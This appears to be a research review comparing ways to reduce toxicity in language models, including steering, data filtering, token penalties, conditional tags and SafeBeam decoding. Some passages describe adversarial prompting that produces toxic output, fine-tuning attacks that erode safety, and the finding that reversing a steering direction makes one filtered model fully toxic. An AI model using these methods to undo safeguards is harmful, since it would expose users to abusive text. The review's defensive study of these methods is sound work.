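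They tested truthfulness and sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. To compare the directions fairly, they adjusted the steering strength so that each one disturbed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the plain difference than the best direction for detection was. They didn't test toxicity, but their findings suggest that higher probe accuracy is weak evidence of better steering.

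The gap between detection and control is much larger for some behaviours. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked a small Gemma model about real and invented places, people and events. A probe told the real ones from the invented ones perfectly, but adding the difference between their average activations made the model invent answers more often. For output formatting, however, a single direction in the same model both detected the format and changed it. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports that directions that identify the language of a text could also switch the language a model writes in.

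*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) offers a partial explanation. Steering worked when the concept's direction lined up with the model's output layer, so that adding it promoted the right words. A measure of this alignment predicted the effect of steering with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 across five models. This suggests that the lists of nearby tokens in the 4chan experiment are more relevant to control than the accuracy of the attention-head probes, though they are less precise. Toxicity is at least partly controllable, since Lee and colleagues made GPT-2 much less toxic by subtracting a probe's direction. It is still unclear how much pretraining on toxic text improves that control, and why.

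Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, studied 50 concepts in four model families and split the effect of a small steering step into three factors:

change in probability of the concept's words ≈ capacity × responsiveness × alignment

Capacity is how strongly the step affects the model's output. Alignment is how well the resulting change favours the concept's words over others, and it can be negative. Responsiveness is √(P(1 − P)), where P is the total probability of those words before the step, so it is small when they are very unlikely. Probes often found directions with low capacity. When Shafran and Geva restricted probes to directions that strongly affect the output, steering improved by 17% to 118% depending on the model, while detection accuracy fell by only 3%.

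An exposed model's toxicity might fall further under steering simply because it starts higher. Suppose steering lowers the logits of all toxic words by the same small amount in two models. If P is the initial probability that the next word is toxic, that probability falls by an amount proportional to P(1 − P), so a model that starts at 4% loses almost twice as many percentage points as one that starts at 2%. This would happen even if toxicity were equally entangled in both models.

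But this can't explain why the exposed Olmo model ended up less toxic than the clean one. As with DExperts, an equal change to both models' logits would have left the exposed model more toxic, because it started out more toxic. Steering must therefore have had a stronger effect on toxic words in the exposed model. This could be because the steering direction was better aligned or because the same ITI setting produced a larger shift.

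The argument also depends on low entanglement leading to fewer side effects. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) describes a case where entanglement seems to have prevented correction. A probe could detect a type of failure in medical answers, but 88% of the signal was shared with computation that the model needed for the task. Steering didn't correct the failure, and erasing the signal lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points.

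*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) tested the link more broadly by steering along 300 features in each of four models. For each feature, Duan calculated its average overlap with its nearest neighbours, a measure similar to the entanglement of Li and colleagues, and counted how many other features the steering disturbed. In GPT-2 small, features with more overlap caused more disturbance, with a rank correlation of 0.47. In Pythia-70M and Llama-3.1-8B, the strength of a feature's direct effect on the output predicted disturbance better than overlap did. Low entanglement seems to help in some models, but it doesn't guarantee steering without side effects.

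The 12 models from the 4chan experiment would be well suited to testing the proposed mechanism directly. Researchers could measure how much toxicity overlaps with the same set of other concepts in each model, then steer all 12 to the same level of toxicity and compare the rise in loss. If the mechanism is right, the models with less overlap should lose less capability.

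## What filtered models gain and lose

Even if exposure makes toxicity easier to steer, filtering may still work better, because a model that rarely writes toxic text may need little correction. Shao and colleagues similarly argue that cleaning the corpus reduces the effort of adjusting the model later. Many experiments show that filtering lowers toxicity before any detoxification. Far fewer apply the same detoxification method to filtered and unfiltered models, which is necessary to test whether filtering reduces the need for correction.

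### How far filtering lowers toxicity

Welbl and colleagues, then at DeepMind, trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on C4 after removing documents with a Perspective toxicity score above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05. The three filters kept 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents. Given toxic openings from RealToxicityPrompts, the model trained on all of C4 had an 87% probability of producing at least one toxic continuation in 25. The filters lowered this probability to 63%, 56% and 41%. For harmless openings, they lowered it from 44% to 28%, 20% and 17%. Human raters also judged the filtered models less toxic.

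Only 0.6% of C4 documents score 0.5 or more, the usual threshold for calling text toxic, so even the mildest filter discarded about 25 documents for every toxic one. Some of the improvement may come from removing borderline text.

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* covers a wider range of thresholds. Its 1.5-billion-parameter models were each trained on a different version of C4 or of the Pile, a collection of 22 sources including books, code and research papers. The table gives the results for C4. The figures for recognition and question answering are percentage changes from the unfiltered model, measured after fine-tuning on those tasks.

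| Documents removed | Data kept | Probability of toxicity, toxic prompts | Probability of toxicity, harmless prompts | Recognition | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 84.6% | 41.8% | 0 | 0 |
| Score above 0.95 | 98% | 84.3% | 41.9% | −0.7 | +0.2 |
| Above 0.9 | 95% | 81.1% | 40.3% | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| Above 0.7 | 86% | 71.3% | 34.8% | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| Above 0.5 | 76% | 65.2% | 30.0% | −1.8 | −2.0 |
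| Above 0.3 | 61% | 55.0% | 19.8% | −5.2 | −2.7 |
| Below 0.06 (inverse filter) | 92% | 87.8% | 49.6% | +1.4 | +1.7 |

Removing only the documents that Perspective scored as most likely to be toxic barely changed what the model wrote. Large reductions in toxicity required removing at least a quarter of the data. Filtering had less effect on the Pile, where removing 40% of the data lowered the probability of toxicity on toxic prompts from 88.9% to 78.5%.

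The same toxicity threshold can remove very different amounts of data. A threshold of 0.5 removed 24% of the data here, but hardly any documents score that high in the version of C4 that Welbl and colleagues used. This is probably partly because the version here had not been filtered with the usual word list, which removes 21% of the data on its own.

Friedrich and colleagues found a similar pattern in image generators. With about eight million training images, 16.6% of outputs were unsafe when none of the training images were. That share rose to 20.6% when 1.2% of the training images were unsafe, 25.5% at 5% and 26.4% at 9.6%. The whole increase came from prompts designed to elicit unsafe images, while on ordinary prompts every model stayed at around 1%.

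Filtering did not eliminate unsafe output. When the researchers discarded every image that any of four classifiers flagged, 13.6% of the output was still unsafe. When they trained on filtered real photographs instead of synthetic images, 23.1% was unsafe. They suspect that the model assembles unsafe pictures from individually safe parts. These results are only a loose guide to toxic language, because the amount of nudity and sexual content in the output closely tracked the share of unsafe training images, but the amount of hateful and humiliating content, the category nearest to toxic language, did not.

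### Treating a model that was already filtered

All these results concern the starting point. Welbl and colleagues went further and applied two detoxification methods to both filtered and unfiltered models. One is an output filter: the model writes up to four continuations, and a separate classifier accepts the first that it considers clearly harmless, or the least toxic of the four if none qualifies. The other is PPLM, which steers with a classifier. The table shows the probability of toxicity on toxic prompts:

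| Pretraining data | No treatment | Output filter | PPLM | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of C4 | 87% | 31% | 76% | 23% |
| Scores up to 0.2 | 63% | 16% | not tested | not tested |
| Scores up to 0.1 | 56% | 13% | not tested | not tested |
| Scores up to 0.05 | 41% | 8% | 37% | 8% |

The output filter removed 64% of the unfiltered model's toxicity and 80% of the most strictly filtered model's. Detoxification can therefore work better on a filtered model, at least relative to the model's initial toxicity.

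Suppose half of a model's continuations of a prompt are toxic, and a perfect classifier chooses among four independent continuations. It fails only when all four are toxic, which happens 6% of the time. If a quarter of the continuations are toxic, it fails 0.4% of the time, so halving the starting toxicity makes failure 16 times rarer. The base model's understanding of toxicity doesn't affect this result, because only the classifier has to recognize toxic text.

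PPLM is a better test of the exposure argument because its classifier reads the base model's own activations. That classifier was somewhat less accurate on the strictly filtered model, with an F1 score of 0.73 instead of 0.78. F1 combines the share of toxic texts the classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct. Yet PPLM reduced toxicity by similar proportions in both models. On toxic prompts, the reduction was 13% in the unfiltered model and 10% in the filtered one. On harmless prompts, it was 43% and 47%, respectively.

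However, Welbl and colleagues tuned PPLM separately for each model, looking for low toxicity with little change to the model's predictions. They chose a step size of 15 for the unfiltered model and 25 for the filtered one. The filtered model may have needed a larger step to reduce its toxicity, or the larger step may simply not have changed its predictions much.

PPLM also worked less well on the filtered model when the continuations were longer. With up to 100 tokens instead of 20, the filtered model's probability of toxicity on toxic prompts was 24% without PPLM and 35% with it, while the unfiltered model's fell from 86% to 80%. The PPLM figures come from a smaller sample of prompts, but that probably doesn't explain an 11-point rise. The rise is the clearest sign in this experiment that filtering can weaken a method that depends on the model's own representations. With PPLM, the filtered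 model was still less than half as likely as the unfiltered one to produce toxic text.

This is direct evidence that filtering can reduce the need for later detoxification. On harmless prompts, for example, the model filtered at 0.1 had a 20% probability of toxicity without detoxification, compared with 25% for the unfiltered model with PPLM. A developer aiming for 25% would not need to detoxify the filtered model.

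In the 4chan experiment, by contrast, the exposed model usually ended up less toxic than the one trained on C4. But Li and colleagues added toxic text to C4, while Welbl and colleagues removed text from it. The two results could both hold if toxicity after treatment is low in a strictly filtered model, higher in one trained on ordinary C4, and low again in one trained on a lot of 4chan text. Neither experiment covers that whole range, and their treatments also differ.

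### Penalising toxic tokens during training

Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *IF-GUIDE*, tried to stop models from learning toxic behaviour without discarding whole documents. Their method relies on influence functions, which estimate how a model's output would change if a piece of training text counted for more. It has four steps:

1. Collect toxic and harmless continuations of prompts. For each group, compute the average gradient of the log-probability, which describes how changing each of the model's parameters would make such continuations more likely.
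2. Score every token in the training data by how far learning it would favour the toxic continuations over the harmless ones.
3. Select tokens with scores in the top 1%, starting with the documents where they are most concentrated, and add their immediate neighbours. Stop at 2% of all tokens.
4. Train a new model that learns to predict the other tokens as usual but receives a penalty for giving the selected ones a high probability.

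The score and the training loss are

score(token) = (g_toxic − g_harmless)ᵀ H⁻¹ g_token

loss = −Σ log p(other tokens) + λ Σ log p(selected tokens)

Each g is a gradient of a log-probability, H describes how sharply the training loss curves as the parameters change, and λ, set to 1, controls the penalty. Discarding the half of the training data that a simpler influence score ranked as most influential had reduced toxicity by only a third and raised perplexity by 21%.

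Coalson and colleagues trained four small models from scratch on a billion tokens of OpenWebText, which each model saw four times. They compared the penalty with a conventional toxicity filter and with DPO. The figures are probabilities of toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts, scored with Detoxify:

| Model | Ordinary training | Toxicity filter | Ordinary training, then DPO | IF-GUIDE | IF-GUIDE, then DPO |
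|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 56.0% | 30.4% | 33.0% | 5.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M | 57.5% | 33.4% | 40.3% | 8.5% | 7.0% |
| Pythia-1B | 59.1% | 35.7% | 43.3% | 6.5% | 4.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 59.3% | 35.0% | 47.8% | 8.5% | 9.2% |

In all four cases, the filtered model was less toxic without any treatment than the unfiltered model after DPO, and filtering did not raise perplexity on non-toxic text. However, the comparison is biased toward the filter because the same classifier, Detoxify, selected the documents to remove and scored the results. When Coalson and colleagues rescored Pythia-1B with a classifier built to detect implicit toxicity, the filtered model scored 41.0% and the DPO model 40.6%. They did not apply DPO to the filtered models, so the experiment shows that a filter can match DPO, but not whether DPO works better or worse after filtering.

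DPO removed a slightly smaller share of toxicity from the models trained with IF-GUIDE than from the ordinary models. It removed 19% to 41% from the ordinary models and 18% to 35% from the three Pythia models trained with IF-GUIDE, but slightly increased toxicity in the Llama model trained with IF-GUIDE. RAD, which uses a separate reward model to choose less toxic words, removed 77% to 83% from the ordinary models and 67% to 74% from the IF-GUIDE models. The exposure argument predicts this weaker response, but the IF-GUIDE models' lower starting toxicity far outweighed it. DPO alone removed 27% of the ordinary Pythia-1B model's toxicity, and would have had to remove 92% to match the Pythia-1B model that had both IF-GUIDE and DPO.

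IF-GUIDE differs from pure filtering because the model still reads the toxic tokens and learns to avoid them. It also damages the model more than filtering does. Perplexity rose by 4% in the smallest model, 19% in Pythia-1B and 29% in the Llama model, so part of IF-GUIDE's advantage over DPO comes from accepting more damage. Coalson and colleagues expect the damage to shrink with more training data.

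Steering experiments on Pythia-1B suggest that the IF-GUIDE model did learn about toxicity. The experiments added multiples of a mean-difference direction for toxicity to the last layer. Subtracting the direction made the ordinary model less toxic, as it usually does, but raised the IF-GUIDE model's probability of toxicity to 100%. Adding it to the IF-GUIDE model had no effect. A developer who applied standard steering would therefore have made this model much more toxic. The direction seems to carry a learned suppression of toxic words, which anyone with access to the weights could reverse.

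The penalty also works on models that were pretrained on unfiltered text. Coalson and colleagues fine-tuned such models with it on up to 800 million tokens and cut the probability of toxicity to between a quarter and an eighth of its original level. Perplexity rose by at most 0.5%, although the extra training may have offset some of the damage. One of the models, Pythia-2.8B, came from another developer and was trained on the Pile. For a developer who can use this method, removing toxic text before pretraining looks less urgent, because fine-tuning afterward achieved much of the reduction with a small fraction of the increase in perplexity.

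### Recognising toxic text

Filtering also affects how well a model can learn to detect abuse. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* fine-tuned each model on labelled examples and tested it on ToxiGen, a collection of offensive stereotypes, and two rounds of DynaHate, which contains hateful statements that people wrote to fool classifiers. Results were measured as area under the ROC curve, where 100 is perfect and 50 is guessing. Removing every C4 document that scored above 0.3 for toxicity lowered the ToxiGen result only from 91.1 to 90.2, but lowered the result on the harder DynaHate round from 84.2 to 75.6. Fine-tuning made up for most of the lost exposure on ToxiGen's ordinary examples but not on DynaHate's deliberately difficult ones.

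The inverse filter removes the least toxic documents, here the 8% of C4 that scored below 0.06, so toxic text makes up a slightly larger share of what remains. The resulting model recognised toxicity better on all four tests than any model trained with a toxicity filter, but it also wrote more toxic text. The improvement in recognition is small enough to need a second run, since the paper's two sets of results for training on all of C4 differ by almost two points on the stereotypes test.

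The researchers advise developers to favour the ability to recognise toxic text during pretraining, since later methods such as instruction tuning and controlled decoding can curb toxic output. But they did not detoxify any of their models, so did not test whether better recognition makes those methods work better. The methods they cite include those of Welbl and colleagues, whose least toxic results came from filtered models.

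In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) repeated the last four billion tokens of OLMo 1B's pretraining, replacing about 5% of the text with Reddit documents that the developers' toxicity filter would have rejected. The original model, trained on filtered text, wrote the least toxic text, but linear probes on its activations were the worst at telling toxic from non-toxic comments. Adding only the non-toxic sentences from Reddit did not improve the probes, so the better recognition came from the toxic sentences rather than the forum's style.

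This is the kind of control the 4chan experiment lacked, but it covers only recognition, and in the 4chan models better recognition did not come with easier detoxification. Rathi and Radford found that the filtering method also matters for medical text. After document filtering, a model trained to refuse medical questions also refused many unrelated ones, while removing individual tokens avoided this.

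### The cost in general ability

Strict filtering removes a lot of useful text. Welbl and colleagues' most strictly filtered model predicted ordinary text about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size. Its accuracy on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, was 34.9%, compared with 50.1% without filtering. The mildest filter lowered accuracy only to 48.5% and barely changed loss on the least toxic documents. Combining it with the output filter halved toxicity, from 31% with the output filter alone to 16% with both. This combination is the best argument for filtering in their results because it greatly reduces toxicity with little loss of ability.

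In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, question answering got gradually worse as the toxicity filter removed more text. When the filter removed 39% of C4, performance fell by 2.7% on average and by 4.4% on questions based on web text, the largest drop. The researchers note that having less training data may be part of the cause. It probably doesn't explain the whole drop, since a quality filter that removed 54% of C4 raised average performance by 0.7%. The documents that Perspective rated most toxic were longer than average and also scored higher for quality. Books, for example, had more profanity and sexual content than other sources in the Pile but also better text.

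### The cost to minority groups

Stranisci and Hardmeier found that filters meant to reduce harm leave groups vulnerable to discrimination even less represented in the data. Welbl and colleagues measured how filtering affects a model's loss on text about different groups. Their unfiltered model predicted sentences about female and male actors nearly equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412, but filtering raised the loss more for sentences about women. The unfiltered model also predicted text about Hispanic Americans better than text about European Americans, but filtering raised the loss more for text about Hispanic Americans than for text about any other ethnic group tested.

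Dialect showed the same pattern. African-American English made up only 0.07% of C4 documents, and the unfiltered model already predicted tweets in it less well than tweets in White-aligned English. Filtering widened the gap. Perspective's scores help explain why. They averaged 0.36 for the African-American English tweets and 0.26 for the others, so a threshold of 0.3 would remove a typical African-American English tweet but keep a typical White-aligned one.

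Human raters gave the filtered model's continuations of tweets in African-American English an average toxicity of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.11 for the unfiltered model's. The harm to speakers of the dialect therefore comes from how poorly the filtered model handles it, not from rudeness towards them. Leaving the corpus unfiltered may not avoid this harm, because many detoxification methods rely on similar classifiers, and Xu and colleagues found that strong detoxification after pretraining makes models worse at handling the same kinds of text.

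### Whether the advantage survives fine-tuning

Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned all their image generators on a small set of attractive pictures that all four classifiers rated safe. Unsafe output rose in every model. At the eight-million-image scale, it rose most in the model trained on the cleanest data, by 8.7 percentage points to 25.3%, compared with 4.4 to 6.0 points in the others. That model still produced the least unsafe output, but the gap between it and the model trained on 9.6% unsafe images shrank from 9.8 points to 6.9. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning made the models better at producing realistic images in general, including unsafe ones.

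About 70% of the benefit of filtering therefore remained after fine-tuning. The fine-tuning was meant to make pictures look better rather than to improve safety, so the result shows how well the benefit lasts but provides little evidence about which model would be easier to correct.

There is less evidence from language models. O'Brien and colleagues report that filtering gives lasting protection against dangerous scientific knowledge. They also report that another team's models, trained on data filtered for harmful text in general, did not consistently resist fine-tuning attacks better than models trained on unfiltered data. For toxic language, Welbl and colleagues did not fine-tune their filtered models, and *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* measured toxic output only before fine-tuning. A developer who filters can expect a less toxic base model, but these experiments do not show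 how much of that advantage would remain after a customer trained the model further on harmless text.

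## Labelling toxic documents instead of removing them

Conditional pretraining keeps the documents that a filter would remove, and tags all text as either toxic or harmless. The model can then learn from toxic text without reproducing it, as long as the developer prompts it with the tag for harmless text.

### What a tag changes

An ordinary base model learns p(text), the probability of a text given everything in the corpus. A conditional model learns two distributions, p(text | good tag) and p(text | bad tag), and the developer uses the first.

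Suppose a corpus has 10,000 documents, of which 400, or 4%, are toxic. A classifier that catches 80% of toxic texts and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones would put the bad tag on 320 toxic documents and 192 harmless ones. The other 9,488 documents would get the good tag, and 80 of them would be toxic. If the model reproduced its training data exactly, and the developer had left a few random documents untagged, it would write toxic text this often:

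| Tag in front of the output | With perfect labels | With these label errors |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0% | 0.8% |
| None | 4% | 4% |
| Bad | 100% | 62.5% |

In this idealised case, a filter using the same labels would keep the same 9,488 documents, so the filtered model would also write toxic text 0.8% of the time. The advantage of tagging is that the model still learns from the 192 harmless documents a filter would have removed, and from 320 toxic ones that may help it recognise abuse.

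A tag can also be wrong for the prompt. If a user's toxic opening follows the good tag, the closest training examples are the 80 toxic documents that the classifier missed, and those probably stay toxic. Tagging individual sentences should help, because many documents contain a toxic sentence followed by a harmless one, and the good tag would then appear between them.

### Five ways to train on toxicity scores

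Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, compared conditional pretraining with ordinary pretraining and four other methods. Each model had 124 million parameters and trained on 3.32 billion tokens from the Pile. Detoxify scored every sentence, and the five methods used its scores differently:

- Filtering drops the documents with the highest average toxicity and repeats the others until the model has trained on the full number of tokens.
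- Conditional training puts a good or bad tag in front of each sentence.
- Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of every token in a toxic sentence, much like the penalty in IF-GUIDE.
- Reward-weighted regression multiplies each sentence's weight in training by e^(−toxicity/β), so toxic sentences count for less.
- Advantage-weighted regression also reweights text, but by how its score compares with an estimate of the score at that point.

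In conditional training, a sentence got the bad tag if Detoxify estimated its probability of being toxic at above about 0.06%, a threshold so strict that the tag covered far more than openly abusive text. The researchers also found that tagging sentences worked substantially better than tagging whole documents.

They then had each model write 4,096 texts without a prompt. The average toxicity score was 0.0141 for the ordinary model and 0.0011 for the conditional one, 92% lower. Filtering gave the second-largest reduction. The two reweighting methods helped only slightly, perhaps because the weights were too mild. With β at 1, the value used for toxicity, reward-weighted regression still gives a sentence scored as certainly toxic 37% of the weight of a harmless one.

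Detoxify both supplied the labels and scored the output, which probably exaggerates the improvement over ordinary pretraining. This overlap should distort the ranking of the five methods less, since all of them used Detoxify's scores.

Korbak and colleagues tested the models by having a version of OpenAI's InstructGPT write prompts likely to produce offensive continuations. Over ten rounds, InstructGPT received the most effective prompts so far as examples for writing new ones. Models trained with unlikelihood training resisted these prompts best by a wide margin, followed by those trained with conditional training and filtering. None of the methods made a model fully robust, and toxicity was still rising after the tenth round.

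Conditional training did little harm to the model's general ability. It slightly improved accuracy on the word-prediction test LAMBADA and came closest to the ordinary model on a set of language-understanding tasks, though the conditional model's output was somewhat less varied. Unlikelihood training made the model robust but led to very low accuracy on LAMBADA.

### Tags from the start or in fine-tuning

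Korbak and colleagues also tested whether a developer could pretrain normally and introduce the toxicity scores later. They took the ordinary model after 50% or 90% of its training and applied the five methods for the remaining 1.66 billion or 300 million tokens. All the resulting models were more toxic than the one trained with tags from the start, and the shorter runs did worse than the longer ones. The models trained with tags only in fine-tuning were also easier to prompt into producing toxic text.

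This is relevant to the case for exposure because ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning amounts to exposure followed by detoxification. With the same total number of tokens, labelling toxic text from the beginning worked better than training on it unlabelled and fine-tuning the model afterwards. Even the shorter fine-tuning run used about a tenth of the training tokens, far more than developers usually use for fine-tuning.

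The comparison is somewhat unfair to late tagging because adding new tags to a trained model made it temporarily worse for about 100 million tokens, a third of the shorter run. The researchers also didn't fine-tune the filtered model, so the experiment doesn't show whether filtering followed by fine-tuning would have worked as well as tagging. They also tried reinforcement learning but left it out because its results were not competitive.

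### Scores and instructions as tags

*Adding Instructions during Pretraining* tested tags written as ordinary text on larger models, with 357 million, 1.3 billion and 8.3 billion parameters. The researchers, from the chip maker NVIDIA, split their corpus into samples of 2,000 tokens and scored each with Perspective. They tried two kinds of tag:

- MEDA puts "toxicity: 0.1" in front of samples that score below 0.1 and "toxicity: 0.5" in front of those that score 0.5 or more.
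- INST uses a sentence instead, such as "This is a non-toxic post. Post:" or its toxic counterpart.

Samples between the two thresholds had no tag. Both methods also left 10% of the toxic samples untagged so that the model would still train on some toxic text in its normal form.

Although the researchers describe MEDA as adding raw scores, it uses only these two values. When they tried scores to two decimal places, the probability of toxicity fell by only 7%, compared with 36% for MEDA. A model may need many examples of the same tag to learn what it means.

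For a fair comparison, they replaced the samples removed by their toxicity filter with non-toxic ones, so the filtered model trained on just as much text. The table shows the probability of toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts, with 25 continuations per prompt, for models trained on 150 million samples:

| Parameters | Ordinary | Filtered | MEDA, no tag in prompt | INST, no tag in prompt | MEDA, good tag | INST, good tag |
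|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 357 million | 35% | 30% | 31% | 33% | 17% | 14% |
| 1.3 billion | 37% | 31% | 34% | 34% | 16% | 14% |
| 8.3 billion | 35% | 28% | not tested | 30% | not tested | 11% |

With the good tag in the prompt, the tagged models were about half as toxic as the filtered ones. In a shorter training run of the smallest model, stricter filtering narrowed the gap but did not close it. Lowering the filter's threshold from 0.5 to 0.35 reduced the probability of toxicity from 29% to 23%, compared with 15% for INST.

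The filtered and ordinary models did not get a matching instruction at test time. Any model might write more politely after "This is a non-toxic post", so part of INST's advantage could come from the prompt alone. But "toxicity: 0.1" should have little effect on a model that never trained on such tags, and MEDA did almost as well as INST, so most of the effect probably comes from pretraining.

The tag also worked better when more of the clean text carried it. As the share of clean samples with INST rose from 11% to 50% to 90%, the smallest model's probability of toxicity fell from 25% to 18% to 14%. The share of toxic samples with a tag stayed the same, so the model seems to need many tagged clean samples to learn what INST stands for.

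Average accuracy on five general benchmarks stayed within about 1.5% of the ordinary model's. The researchers also compared INST with another team's published results for DExperts on a similar model. DExperts reduced the probability of toxicity slightly more (69.5% vs. 63.5%) but lowered benchmark accuracy much more (15% vs. 1.3%).

### Tags against 4chan posts

In their 4chan experiment, Li and colleagues included MEDA and INST as rivals to plain exposure:

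| Model | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, no treatment | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| Clean, medium steering | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 |
| MEDA | 22.02 | 28.32 | 2.71 |
| INST | 18.99 | 30.09 | 2.73 |
| 10% 4chan, weak steering | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |

With weak steering, the exposed model was less toxic than both tagged models on both sets of prompts and had a lower loss. Li and colleagues conclude that adding toxic text is simpler than tagging and avoids distorting the language with artificial strings.

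But the tags worked much less well here than in the original study. On RealToxicityPrompts, MEDA's toxicity was only 9% below the untreated clean model's, and INST's only 3% below. The NVIDIA researchers had reported reductions of more than half on the same collection, though with a different measure. INST's loss was also 0.13 above the clean model's, equivalent to a 14% rise in perplexity, whereas they had reported a rise of less than 1%.

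One reason could be the form of the tags. Li and colleagues describe MEDA as adding the actual Perspective score, which resembles the version that performed poorly in the original study, but that would not explain INST's results. Another possible reason is the training corpus, which they do not specify for the tagged models. If it was C4, where only about 0.6% of documents count as toxic, the models had few toxic examples to learn the difference between the tags from.

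The comparison therefore doesn't show that unlabelled toxic text is better than labelled toxic text. A direct test would add the same 4chan posts to the pretraining data of two models, tag the posts for only one of them, and then steer both. If the tagged model were less toxic at the same loss, developers could get the benefits of exposure without relying entirely on later detoxification.

### A warning tag inside unsafe text

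In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, on text that included a special token as a warning of unsafe content. They inserted the token at random positions in each passage their classifiers flagged as unsafe, amounting to 5% of the passage's length, and never in safe text. They also tried 3% and 10%, but 5% gave the lowest attack success rate.

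*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) explains that the model learns to predict this tag like any other token. This gives the developer a detector inside the model:

p(tag comes next) ≈ 0.05 × p(the passage is unsafe)

A tag in front of a text teaches the model what to write given the label. A tag inside the text teaches it to estimate the label from what it has written so far. The harmfulness tag therefore needs a decoding method that acts on the estimate, and Maini and colleagues call theirs SafeBeam. It extends beam search, which develops several continuations in parallel and keeps the most probable ones. At each step, SafeBeam does the following:

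1. It extends each of the k current continuations with several likely next tokens.
2. For every extended version, it computes the total probability of the text so far.
3. It looks one token ahead to find the probability that the harmfulness tag would come next.
4. It discards the half of the candidates with the highest tag probabilities.
5. From the rest, it keeps the k most probable continuations and repeats the process.

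At the end, it returns the most probable continuation that remains. Suppose the text so far is "My neighbour is a complete", with four candidates for the next word and k set to 2:

| Next word | Probability | Probability of the tag afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| idiot | 0.40 | 4% | discarded |
| stranger | 0.25 | 0.1% | kept |
| disgrace | 0.20 | 2% | discarded |
| mystery | 0.15 | 0.2% | kept |

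Ordinary beam search would have kept "idiot" and "stranger". Because SafeBeam always discards half the candidates, it can reject good wording when all of them are harmless, and it must keep some even when all of them are unsafe. It also takes more computation than ordinary beam search because it looks ahead from every candidate.

Like self-debiasing and ITI, SafeBeam depends on what the model itself knows about harmful text. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) uses the model's safety estimate more simply. It adds a "safe" or "unsafe" label after every segment of the pretraining text and an end-of-text token after each unsafe label, so the model learns to stop writing once it has labelled its own output unsafe.

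### How much the harmfulness tag adds

Maini and colleagues tested whether the tag's effect survives benign fine-tuning on school mathematics problems. After this fine-tuning, the attack success rate was about 8% for a model pretrained with the tag, and about 30% for a model that had ordinary pretraining and was trained with the tag only during instruction fine-tuning.

The gap probably overstates what early tagging contributes. The model at 8% appears to have had the full SafeLM recipe, which also includes rewritten harmful text, examples of refusals and moral lessons. The other model had none of these in pretraining. Two further results from the same study help to separate the effects:

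| Pretraining | Where the tag appeared | Attack success rate after benign fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Nowhere | 38.8% |
| Ordinary | Fine-tuning only | about 30% |
| With the other safety data | Nowhere | 20.0% |
| With the other safety data | Pretraining | about 8% |

Tagging during pretraining, presumably together with SafeBeam, lowered the rate by about 12 points, or 60%. Tagging only during fine-tuning lowered it by about nine points, or 23%. Tagging during pretraining looks better, but the two reductions were measured against different starting models. A cleaner test would add the tag to ordinary pretraining and change nothing else.

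These figures measure compliance, not toxic language. The best time to introduce the tag may also depend on how developers use it. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* reports that starting interventions at the beginning of pretraining was safest with SafeBeam, while starting midway was safest with ordinary decoding.

### What tags share with plain exposure

A tagged model trains on the same toxic text as an unfiltered one, so if exposure helps a model recognise toxicity, the tagged model should benefit too. The evidence on this is mixed. *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* tested how well models could identify insults, lewd language and other offensive text when given 32 labelled examples in the prompt. The smaller models all had an area under the ROC curve close to 50, the chance level. At 8.3 billion parameters, the ordinary model scored 54.7, the filtered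 model 61.0 and the INST model 61.7.

Labels may have helped the INST model learn from the toxic text, since the ordinary model was trained on similar text without labels and scored lower. But the filtered model did almost as well without the toxic samples. This conflicts with *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, where filtering made models worse at recognizing toxic text. The NVIDIA filter may have done less harm because it removed only about 4% of the samples and replaced them.

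*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026), a newer experiment, gives some support to learning from the harmful text itself. It replaces the short tag with a comment averaging about 53 tokens. A language model writes each comment in the first person, judging the preceding text against a written list of values. The researchers added comments to all the documents their classifier rated harmful and to an equal amount of harmless text.

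The resulting three-billion-parameter models resisted harmful requests better than both an ordinary model and one that did not learn from the harmful documents. In a smaller version of the experiment, Minder and colleagues trained a model to predict the comments but not the harmful documents around them. This model did little better than one trained without comments on a test of whether it followed the listed values. The comments seem to have worked best when the model also learned the text they referred to, although this test did not measure toxic language.

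Tagging toxic documents, rather than just including them, lets developers control the model before post-training starts. If the documents are untagged, someone has to find a steering direction or train the model on preferences. With conditional pretraining, a few words at the start of the prompt may be enough. Developers could also combine the two approaches. For example, they could run a model trained with tags once with each tag, and its logits might replace the separate expert and anti-expert in DExperts, though these studies did not test this.

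### Label errors

Tagging, like filtering, needs a classifier, and the classifier's errors can be large. Minder and colleagues checked the classifier released with SafeLM by having Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 rescore a sample of flagged documents. Of the documents the classifier had given the highest severity rating, Claude gave only about 3% the same rating. Some of the others may still have been harmful, but less severely.

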